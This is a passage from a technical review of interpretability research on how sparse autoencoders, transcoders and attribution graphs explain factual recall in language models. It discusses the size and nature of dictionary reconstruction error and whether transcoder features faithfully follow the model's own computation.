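Addition is also easier to check. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation over all 10,000 sums and saw stripes and grids. A plot of the layer-1 feature for Michael Jordan over all first names and surnames would probably show a single dot, and plots of the mixed features might show scattered dots. Even with addition, the researchers made mistakes when they relied on examples of ordinary text, and at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. Labels for name features usually rest on such text examples.

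### From city to state to capital

In the best-known graph of a factual prompt, by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls two facts in a row to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which together with features for saying a capital lead to "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

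This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, which a plain table of cities and capitals would not need. But the graph starts with features for Dallas and links them to Texas by a single edge, so it shows how the model combines two facts without showing how the model looks up either one. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from their successful cases, and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

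*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automated the grouping of features and applied it to all 50 states, using the open model Gemma 2 2B. The program runs each feature on a few related prompts and names it after the word it fires on most or the word it seems to promote. The graph for Dallas had 1,182 features, and the program placed 458 of them into eight groups. An earlier version labelled by hand used only 21 features.

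They then suppressed the features for one state's city, name and capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. The rate was 77.8% for characters and their books' authors, 41.7% for products and the founders of the companies that make them, and 18.9% for paintings and their painters. When the target was Austin, 40 of 49 trials succeeded, while randomly chosen features never worked.

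Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to the changes, which makes their successes more convincing. But for each pair they counted only the best result from several combinations of features, and some combinations included features that promote the answer directly. Amplifying a "say Austin" feature can make the model say "Austin" without any lookup. The overall success rate therefore shows that the groups have roughly the right labels, but it is weaker evidence that one group leads to the next as the graph suggests.

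A simpler method gives similar results for facts about countries. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations rose and fell together over a prompt. This produced groups for countries, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city". Swapping one country's group for another's made the model give the new country's answer in 96% of cases on average, and swapping both the country and the relation worked in 90%. Most country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups were concentrated in later ones.

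A country name like "China" is usually a single token, so the first layer can identify it without combining tokens. Deng and colleagues' links are also correlations, so they cannot show how features for China lead to "Beijing".

Lindsey and colleagues used features for names to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for known people suppress them. This explains why the model answers or declines, but not why the features for known people respond to Jordan and not to Batkin.

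### Facts that change with time

Some facts depend on a date as well as an entity. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, built graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture that mention a year between 2020 and 2024. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B, mainly the first. If N_i is the set of features in graph i at the tokens that express the year, they looked for the features that all graphs share and those that all graphs for a given year y share:

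C_all = ∩_i N_i

C_y = ∩_{i: year(i)=y} N_i

In Gemma, 31 features appeared whatever the year was. They responded to things like four-digit years. About 40 more were common to each particular year. Some of these also responded to events and people of the time, including one in layer 7 for the coronavirus pandemic.

Govindan and colleagues compared the probability of the answer for the stated year with that of the answer the model would give to "who most recently won?". For 2020, the answer for the stated year was more probable by 0.052. After they inverted the activations of the 31 shared features, it was 0.035 less probable than the other answer. Inverting the activations of 31 random features barely changed the difference.

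The targeted intervention also lowered the answers' score for 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, compared with a drop to 0.736 for the random features, and the model gave more answers that were right for neither reading of the question. So the model needs these features to take account of the year, but they may have other functions too.

Adding a year was harder than removing one. When the researchers amplified the features for 2020 fivefold on questions without a date, the score for the 2020 answers rose from 0.071 to 0.177, about half of the 0.351 the model reached when the question stated the year. They suspect that attention is part of the problem, since their method changes how the model represents time but not how attention uses that information.

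The study helps explain how a model represents the year in a question. By design, it leaves out the features at the tokens for the person, team or office, so it doesn't explain how a model combines "president" with "2020" to arrive at a name.

### Graphs before and after an edit

Researchers can also change a single fact in the model's weights and see which part of the graph changes. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used MEMIT, an editing method that adjusts the weights of several MLP layers, to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma 2 2B. It then compared the graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. The features that changed included ones for the history and geography of the two cities.

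Most differences between graphs from before and after an edit mean little. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the new graphs counted as having appeared since the edit, but only 14% had increased by more than features typically changed on prompts about facts the edit was supposed to leave alone. When Friedman and Song added the highest-ranked features to the unedited model, its score for the new answer rose more than when they added the same number of features chosen by influence alone.

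The graph mainly shows the new fact's effects on later features, and the edited lookup itself is harder to see. The transcoder still predicts the outputs of the original MLP layers, so much of what the edit changed ends up in the error nodes. A score for how much of the influence on the answer runs through features instead of error nodes fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly moved on prompts about other facts. Any successful edit would probably have this effect, so the result does not show how well the transcoder captures facts that the model learned in training.

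### What frozen attention leaves out

In all the attribution graphs above, an edge from the name to the end of the prompt passes through attention heads. The graph can show that a head carried information about basketball, but not why it read from "Jordan" or why it was more active than a head that would have retrieved Jordan's country. According to Geva and colleagues, the relation reaches the final token before the model extracts the attribute. If the relation then acts by changing the attention patterns, the graph has no edge for that effect.

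Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's score for reading from position k while it is at position q is essentially

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix of weights. If an SAE describes each residual stream as a sum of features f_i, with activations a_i at position q and b_j at position k, then

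score = Σ_{i,j} a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms for biases and errors

Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention to a position. The actual attention also depends on the head's scores for all other positions, so these terms alone do not explain it.

The closest example to an ordinary fact is a French prompt for the opposite of "petit", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried these edges, and that features for "opposite" at the reading position helped determine where the heads attended. When they suppressed those features, the model's predictions shifted towards synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". The relation therefore affects what the heads fetch, and one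 might expect the same for "plays the sport of".

Some questions may not require the model to retrieve the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with yellow. Instead, some attention heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to no. A graph computed with frozen attention would not show this comparison, even though it decides the answer.

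Kamath and colleagues had to replace transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to find out which heads carry an edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. With SAEs at every layer, each edge crosses only one layer, but edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. This makes it easier to explain why a head read from a name, but harder to trace how the MLP layers looked up that name.

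Kamath and colleagues ran into that difficulty with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The attention heads attended to the right option because "correct answer" features were active there, and shifting these features to another option could change the model's choice. The "correct answer" features seemed to arise from features for 1945 combined with features for the end of the war in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from the question's tokens, so the researchers could not work out how the model connected the war with the year.

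## How much do sparse dictionaries leave unexplained, and is it more for facts?

Error nodes have blocked many traces besides the one about World War II. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported in a joint review of attribution-graph research that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. These nodes represent what a sparse dictionary failed to reproduce, so if dictionaries do worst on the names of people and places, the graphs will be least informative about fact lookup.

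### Ways to measure what is missing

The simplest measure compares a dictionary's output with the true activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation over a large body of text. A perfect copy scores 0, and a dictionary that always outputs the average scores 1. For a transcoder, x is the true output of the MLP layer.

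The share of variance explained treats all directions alike. Suppose the direction for "plays basketball" accounts for 3% of the variance in the residual stream at athletes' names. A dictionary could then explain 97% of the variance and still omit the sport. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the model's loss increases, which is called the delta loss. A cruder test counts how often the most likely next token stays the same.

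The two kinds of measure can give different results. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries for the residual stream, the MLP layers and the attention layers left roughly similar fractions of variance unexplained, but substituting the residual stream dictionaries raised the loss more than substituting the others. That makes sense, because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, while an MLP layer's output is only one addition to it.

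Attribution graphs have two further measures, which Anthropic's team introduced in 2025 and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more:

completeness = Σ_t I_t (1 − e_t) / Σ_t I_t

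I_t is the influence of node t on the output and e_t is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it only counts paths that run from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through any error node. Every path traced backwards ends at either a token or an error node, so the score is

replacement = I_tokens / (I_tokens + I_errors)

Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, so completeness is 0.8. If the paths are three steps long, only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of the influence on the output traces back to the tokens, and that fraction is the replacement score.

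Shorter paths explain much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got similar completeness scores with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and with separate transcoders (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40, so the difference in path length is enough to account for the gap in replacement scores. Recognising a name seems to take several layers in many models, and a graph that represented each of those layers separately would lose some of the influence it traces at every one.

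### How large is the error?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Anthropic's 2025 cross-layer transcoders left less unexplained, even though they had to reproduce the MLP outputs of every layer.

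Other groups have since trained their own. The joint review includes tests on GPT-2, some using transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Dictionary | Model | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
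| SAEs, up to 34 million features | Claude 3 Sonnet | under 300 | up to 35% | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | Anthropic's 18-layer model | 88 | about 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 21.7% | – |
| Transcoders with a linear connection | GPT-2 | – | 22.6% | 0.72 |
| Cross-layer transcoders from *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | – | 20% to 30% | 0.8 |

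These rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, layers and test texts differ. The transcoders from CLT-Forge leave about twice as much variance unexplained as the one for Anthropic's 18-layer model, yet their graphs score higher, with a completeness of 0.95. Even for the same dictionary, the scores depend on the prompt. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both graph scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. One proposed explanation is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. Prompts that test facts are usually a single short sentence, so averages over longer texts may not apply to them.

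The choice of text matters just as much for next-token agreement. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement between Anthropic's 18-layer model and its transcoder version only on tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a narrow set of prompts about managing an AI agent's memory. The 50% figure is probably the better guide for facts, since the model's correct answer to the Michael Jordan prompt had a probability of 65% and would have qualified for that test.

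A dictionary can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In the joint review, researchers trained the GPT-2 transcoders further so that the model's predictions would change less when it ran on all of them at once. The divergence from the model's original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed, but the graphs' replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

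Pruning a graph leaves still more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues computed the completeness of pruned graphs, counting every deleted node as error. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default settings, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes. A graph small enough to study in detail therefore leaves out a good deal that the dictionary captured.

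A dictionary can have a low average error without capturing any facts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares trained Pythia models of many sizes with ones that have random weights and so have learned no facts. It found that, in many settings, SAEs reconstructed the activations of both kinds about equally well.

### What the error contains

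If dictionaries were merely too small, the error would consist of features they had not learned yet, and larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the activation:

ε ≈ B x

They called the part of the error that the regression predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction d (of length 1), the error contains the part of the activation x that lies along d, which is (d · x) d. A linear map can calculate this from x, so missing features can produce linear error. Nonlinear error needs another explanation. For example, the dictionary might activate features that do not apply, or the model might represent some information in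 a form other than directions.

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and roughly half in typical cases. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe on the activation explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length for most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers. Some of the linear error comes from the known tendency of SAEs to produce reconstructions that are too short, in this case by about 10%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, and the measured similarity was around 0.5.

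Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly. This fits an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that the total error seems to level off above zero as SAEs grow. If both trends continue, no SAE, however large, will eliminate the error at a fixed level of sparsity. But this is an extrapolation, and the error might level off at a lower value if more features could be active at once.

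New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the linear error. Features from the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features. Relative to its size, it still increased the model's loss roughly as much as the linear error did.

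Two attempted remedies had only small effects. A slower, more thorough method for choosing the active features reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues could also predict 6% to 10% of the error at one layer from the reconstructions of earlier model components. This could help with attribution graphs by connecting a small part of an error node to earlier features. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

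A missing feature for a particular person would be part of the linear error, so a larger dictionary should eventually recover it. The nonlinear error is a greater concern for explaining how MLP layers combine names, because nobody has shown that it consists of features.

### Does the error do more damage than noise?

Later layers tolerate some noise, so a reconstruction error might be harmless if it were random. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with activations he had altered by a random error of equal length. For the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. He called the SAE errors "pathological" because they seemed systematically worse than expected from their size.

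The comparison with random directions may have been unfair. Activations occupy only part of the space available to them, so a random direction lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. Later layers are unlikely to respond much to those. Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, therefore replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that SAE errors were then no longer unusually damaging.

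This makes the errors easier to understand, but they can still do damage. An SAE error changes the model's predictions about as much as moving the activation the same distance towards the activation for some other text. At an athlete's name, such a move could well alter information about the athlete. Gurnee's results also varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as expected and many others far more.

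### Why dictionaries should miss rare names

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours the ones that reduce the loss most. Suppose a possible feature would be active on a fraction p of all tokens. Each time, it would reduce the squared error by g and add a sparsity penalty of λa, where a is its activation. On average it would lower the training loss by

p (g − λa)

per token. If a "basketball" feature applies to one token in 10,000 and a feature for one particular player to one token in 10 million, the player's feature has to be a thousand times as useful on each occasion to earn its place. It might reduce the error more when it applies, because it is more specific, but hardly by that much.

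Word frequencies suggest that larger dictionaries would be slow to cover rarer concepts. The second most common word in a language is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. If concepts follow the same pattern, doubling a dictionary's size extends it only to concepts half as common as before. Templeton and colleagues studied groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found a systematic relationship between how often a concept appears in text and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it.

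For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 had no dedicated feature that the team could find.

This shows that a model can contain information about things for which a dictionary has no feature, but not how large the dictionary's error is when the model processes their names. The SAE might represent a borough without its own feature quite well by combining features for London, suburbs and local government. The test also covered only one layer, and the model may represent some boroughs more distinctly in another layer.

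The nominal size of a dictionary can be misleading too. Around 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working features. In the SAE with 1 million features, only 2% were dead. Most dead features are probably useless, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number. But a working feature for someone whose name appears once in 100 million tokens would probably also count as dead, because the name would most likely not be in the sample.

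Dictionaries are also trained on far less text than the models they describe. CLT-Forge trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens. A name that appears once in 10 million tokens would occur about 30 times in that text. Language models like this one train on trillions of tokens, so the name would appear at least 100,000 times in the model's training text. The model therefore had many more chances to learn about the person than the transcoder had to learn a feature for the name.

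However, a sparse dictionary should still capture some parts of a fact. "Plays basketball" applies to thousands of people, so even a small dictionary will probably have a feature for it. After the model has looked up an obscure player, an SAE could represent the result fairly well as "plays basketball" plus "American" plus a few other features, and lose mainly what distinguishes this player from similar ones. A transcoder that replaces the lookup layers has a harder task, because it must compute the sport from the parts of the name. Without a feature for that name, it has to rely on features that respond to several unrelated names, or leave the result in the error term. If this reasoning is right, the error should be larger for transcoders in the lookup layers than for SAEs in later layers.

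### Which text do dictionaries reconstruct worst?

Some measurements break the error down by position or by token, and the results are mixed. Earlier work on Gemma 2 had found that SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a text more accurately, so Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text from their analysis. The prompts used to study facts are much shorter than 200 tokens. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name comes almost at the beginning, where SAEs should do better than average. An attribution graph of such a prompt may therefore overstate how well dictionaries reconstruct names in the middle of an article.

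In the first few layers, the identity of the current token predicted the size of the error better than a linear probe on the activation did. Some tokens are therefore consistently harder to reconstruct in those layers, which in many models assemble names. Engels and colleagues did not separate names from other words, but they found that large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do. If athletes' names are hard for a small dictionary to reconstruct, they are likely to be hard for a larger one too, even if its average error is lower.

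Gurnee's list of the 20 tokens on which SAE reconstructions did the most excess damage also seemed to consist mostly of rare tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over a few occurrences varies more than an average over thousands. Rare tokens would therefore tend to appear at both the top and bottom of such a ranking even if frequency made no difference.

A dictionary can leave almost all of a model's processing of unusual text unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that refused a request to write malware in which the user had disguised the words with misspellings and random capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. They point out that this text is very different from the transcoder's training data. A rare name in an ordinary sentence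 is much less unusual, and it is unclear how much of the problem carries over.

### A test with cities

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) directly tested SAEs on facts in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They chose 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent GPT-2 small could correctly name. Because the model is weak, each prompt started with five examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada".

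Chaudhary and Geiger then tried to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, by replacing some of the features at the city's token with the values those features have for another city. If the right features of Toronto are given Tokyo's values, the model should give Japan as Toronto's country and still give North America as its continent. In a second set of experiments, they tried to change the continent and preserve the country. For each SAE, a training procedure selected the features to replace, and they tested the selection on pairs of cities that had not appeared together in training.

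The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the country and one for preserving the continent. The paper compares the SAEs with two alternatives. The first replaces individual entries of the residual stream vector, which the paper calls neurons. The second, distributed alignment search, uses labelled examples to find directions for this specific task. It serves as an upper limit because SAEs are trained without such labels.

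They also measured how many of the facts the model still got right when it used an SAE's reconstruction at the city's token, with no features replaced. The table gives the results for changing the country, in percent.

| | Facts kept, layer 1 | Separation score, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 | Separation score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 71 | 100 | 73 |
| Distributed alignment search | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
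| OpenAI's SAE | 95 | 73 | 88 | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 56 | 43 | 77 | 64 |
| Apollo's SAE, trained on the model's outputs | 67 | 54 | 83 | 44 |
| Apollo's SAE, trained on outputs and later layers | 1 | 59 | 84 | 44 |

Every SAE lost some of the facts. OpenAI's lost the fewest and was the only one that separated country from continent about as well as the neurons did. Distributed alignment search succeeded in separating them, which shows that the model keeps the two kinds of information in separate directions that an SAE could in principle have found.

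An intervention that changes nothing would get a separation score of about 50, because it always preserves the continent and almost never changes the country. Several of the SAEs scored close to that or below it. But the task is slightly unnatural, because a city's country determines its continent. A feature meaning "in Japan" might reasonably help the model answer "Asia" as well, and it would then score badly even though it sensibly describes the model's knowledge.

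The results for lost facts bear more directly on reconstruction error, though one of them looks odd. With the second of Apollo's SAEs at layer 1, the model kept only 1% of the facts, yet replacing features in the same SAE changed the country correctly 86% of the time. Those edits would be unlikely to work so often if the reconstruction had destroyed the model's knowledge of cities. The 1% may reflect a quirk of the substitution, so it is weak evidence.

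Even the more plausible losses do not show that SAEs lose more factual information than other information, because Chaudhary and Geiger did not measure how the same substitutions affected predictions that require no factual knowledge. The model lost 44% of its facts with Bloom's SAE, but it might have lost just as much of its grammar. The SAEs were also early ones for a small model from 2019, and newer dictionaries may do better.

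The test was probably easier than looking up an athlete. Cities that have single-token names and that GPT-2 small can recall facts about are mostly well known, so a dictionary is more likely to have features for them. The model also does not have to combine tokens to identify them. The test therefore gives no information about the part of the computation that Google DeepMind's team could not explain in Pythia.

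### An experiment that would separate facts from rarity

None of these studies compares the error on facts with the error on other text that is equally rare. Dictionaries represent rare things poorly, so a large error on athletes' names could mean that facts are especially hard to capture, or only that most athletes are seldom mentioned.

Researchers could build on the athlete study by training transcoders for MLP layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B and counting how often each of the 1,500 athletes appears in the model's public training data. For comparison, they would need other, equally frequent two-token phrases that the model also has to recognise as a unit, such as technical terms. Each phrase should appear at the same position in its prompt as the athlete's name, since position affects the error.

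The overall size of the error would not be the best thing to compare, because most of it might have nothing to do with the sport. The non-linear excess from the athlete study is more specific, because it isolates what depends on the combination of the two name tokens. Let y be the true output of an MLP layer, ŷ the transcoder's version and ε the difference between them. Let u be the direction in which attention head L16H20 reads a sport. Since y = ŷ + ε, and the excess is only a sum and difference of averages, it splits exactly into two parts:

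excess(u · y) = excess(u · ŷ) + excess(u · ε)

Dividing the last term by the first gives the share of name-specific information about the sport that the transcoder missed. One could calculate the same share for the other phrases, using a direction that later layers read from them.

Rarity would be enough to explain the athletes' share in the error if equally rare phrases had a similar share. If the athletes' share were clearly higher at every level of frequency, something about facts would be hard to represent with sparse dictionaries. Repeating the measurement with larger transcoders would help distinguish missing features from the kind of error that does not shrink. If the gap closed as the transcoders grew, that would point to missing features.

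Researchers could also test whether the model uses what the transcoder missed. They could add the transcoder's error for Babe Ruth to its output for Michael Jordan and see which sport the model predicts. If it predicted "baseball", much of the information about the sport must have been in the error. Swapping errors between two basketball players, which keeps the sport the same, would show whether the swap itself disrupts the model.

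## Do sparse features follow the steps the model itself takes?

Transcoders could reproduce the outputs of Pythia's five lookup layers without error for all 1,500 athletes by using one feature per athlete. This would replace the model's table with the transcoders' own, and measuring the error would not reveal the difference.

SAEs carry less of this risk. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains that an SAE only has to describe what the activations contain, while a transcoder models a computation. Different computations can give the same result, as different sorting algorithms do. Olah also sees a limit to how far a transcoder can diverge from the model, because transcoders have to match the model's state after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. So accurate transcoders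 for Pythia's five layers would get the intermediate results between layers right, but they might not show how each layer computes its result.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah demonstrated the problem with a network whose mechanism is simple. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this network found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input much more common than the others, so that it filled 5% of the training data:

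p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The transcoder's "datapoint feature" detects p and outputs p. The features for the first three numbers also shifted and no longer respond to p. The original network treats p like any other input, so the memorisation of p was introduced by the transcoder.

The sparsity penalty explains why, since p needs three active features without the datapoint feature but only one with it. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether such features formed.

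The two mechanisms give the same outputs on p but respond differently to a small change in it. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the datapoint feature has an activation of 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 on p. If the first number in p rises to 1.1, the network raises only the first output, while the datapoint feature raises all three by 0.1.

Common names meet both of Olah's conditions. "Michael Jordan" recurs in the training text, and using one feature for the whole name is sparser than using several for its parts. Olah notes that datapoint features are fine if the model has memorised the input too, and, unlike the toy model, a model that knows Jordan's sport has certainly memorised something about his name. But because the name meets both conditions, we should expect a large transcoder to have a "Michael Jordan" feature whether or not the model has any corresponding unit, so we learn little about the model by finding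 one.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The datapoint feature above gives a 1 in every entry. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating this in full would take a great deal of compute, but one can estimate it by comparing how the two matrices act on random vectors. The penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

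Matching the Jacobian may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could match it artificially by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian but are hardly ever active. A perfect match might also be undesirable, because if a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will reflect those things too. Olah calls the work preliminary and has low confidence in all of it.

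### Checks against real layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian test to Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that copy a single neuron. The other features together reached only about 0.05. Superposition could explain why the overall similarity is well below 1, but it doesn't explain the 0.05 well, since features that followed the layer's computation should contribute more. Features that copy a neuron are also rare in early layers, where models start to assemble names.

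Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a pair with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in the other. If most features corresponded to steps in the model, we would expect the two transcoders to share more of them.

Their results for two-word phrases are especially relevant to names. They searched for transcoder features and neurons that detect each of 1,500 phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. With neurons, this was true for almost none of the phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. A feature for a pair of words may correspond to something the model spreads over many neurons, or it may exist only in the transcoder.

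Most models have no list of true units to compare sparse features with. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once, which made the neurons fairly easy to interpret. They then gave a transcoder 8,192 features with the same limit of 8, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalised error was only 0.01, but when they matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709.

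An SAE trained on the same layer's outputs did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465, so the experiment supports using transcoders over SAEs. The average similarity also counts rarely active neurons as much as common ones, while mistakes about rare neurons barely affect the error. That could account for some of the gap, but it would be a problem for studying facts, since most names are rare. The model has too little knowledge of the world for a direct test of this.

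### Chains that collapse into one step

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge from the model's own steps, because a feature that reads from one layer can supply the outputs of many later ones. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, this reduced a chain of seven steps to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter graph leaves out interactions that appear in the graph from separate transcoders. There, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the model does this too, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful, though the separate transcoders might also be wrong.

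Some collapsing is harmless. The residual stream in many models grows exponentially with depth, and each layer rescales it before reading it, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information so that later layers can read it. Merging these repeated steps into one loses little and makes the graph more robust, since a single missing feature can break a long chain. Merging is a problem when the steps compute different things.

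*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a toy model that computes a logical function, a cross-layer transcoder rewrote a circuit of several steps as a sum of single steps. For example, suppose a network's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks that both are true. If each input is 0 or 1, the answer is yes for only four combinations of inputs. Four features in the first layer, one for each combination, could write the final answer directly and skip the intermediate results.

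The paper finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for a feature depends on its activation and on the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes equally long vectors to four layers, the joined vector is √4 = 2 times as long as a single one. Four separate features would incur up to four times the penalty of one. Once a feature is active, using it to replace computation in later layers therefore adds relatively little to the penalty. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. Separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour, but without a known mechanism we can't be sure which is right.

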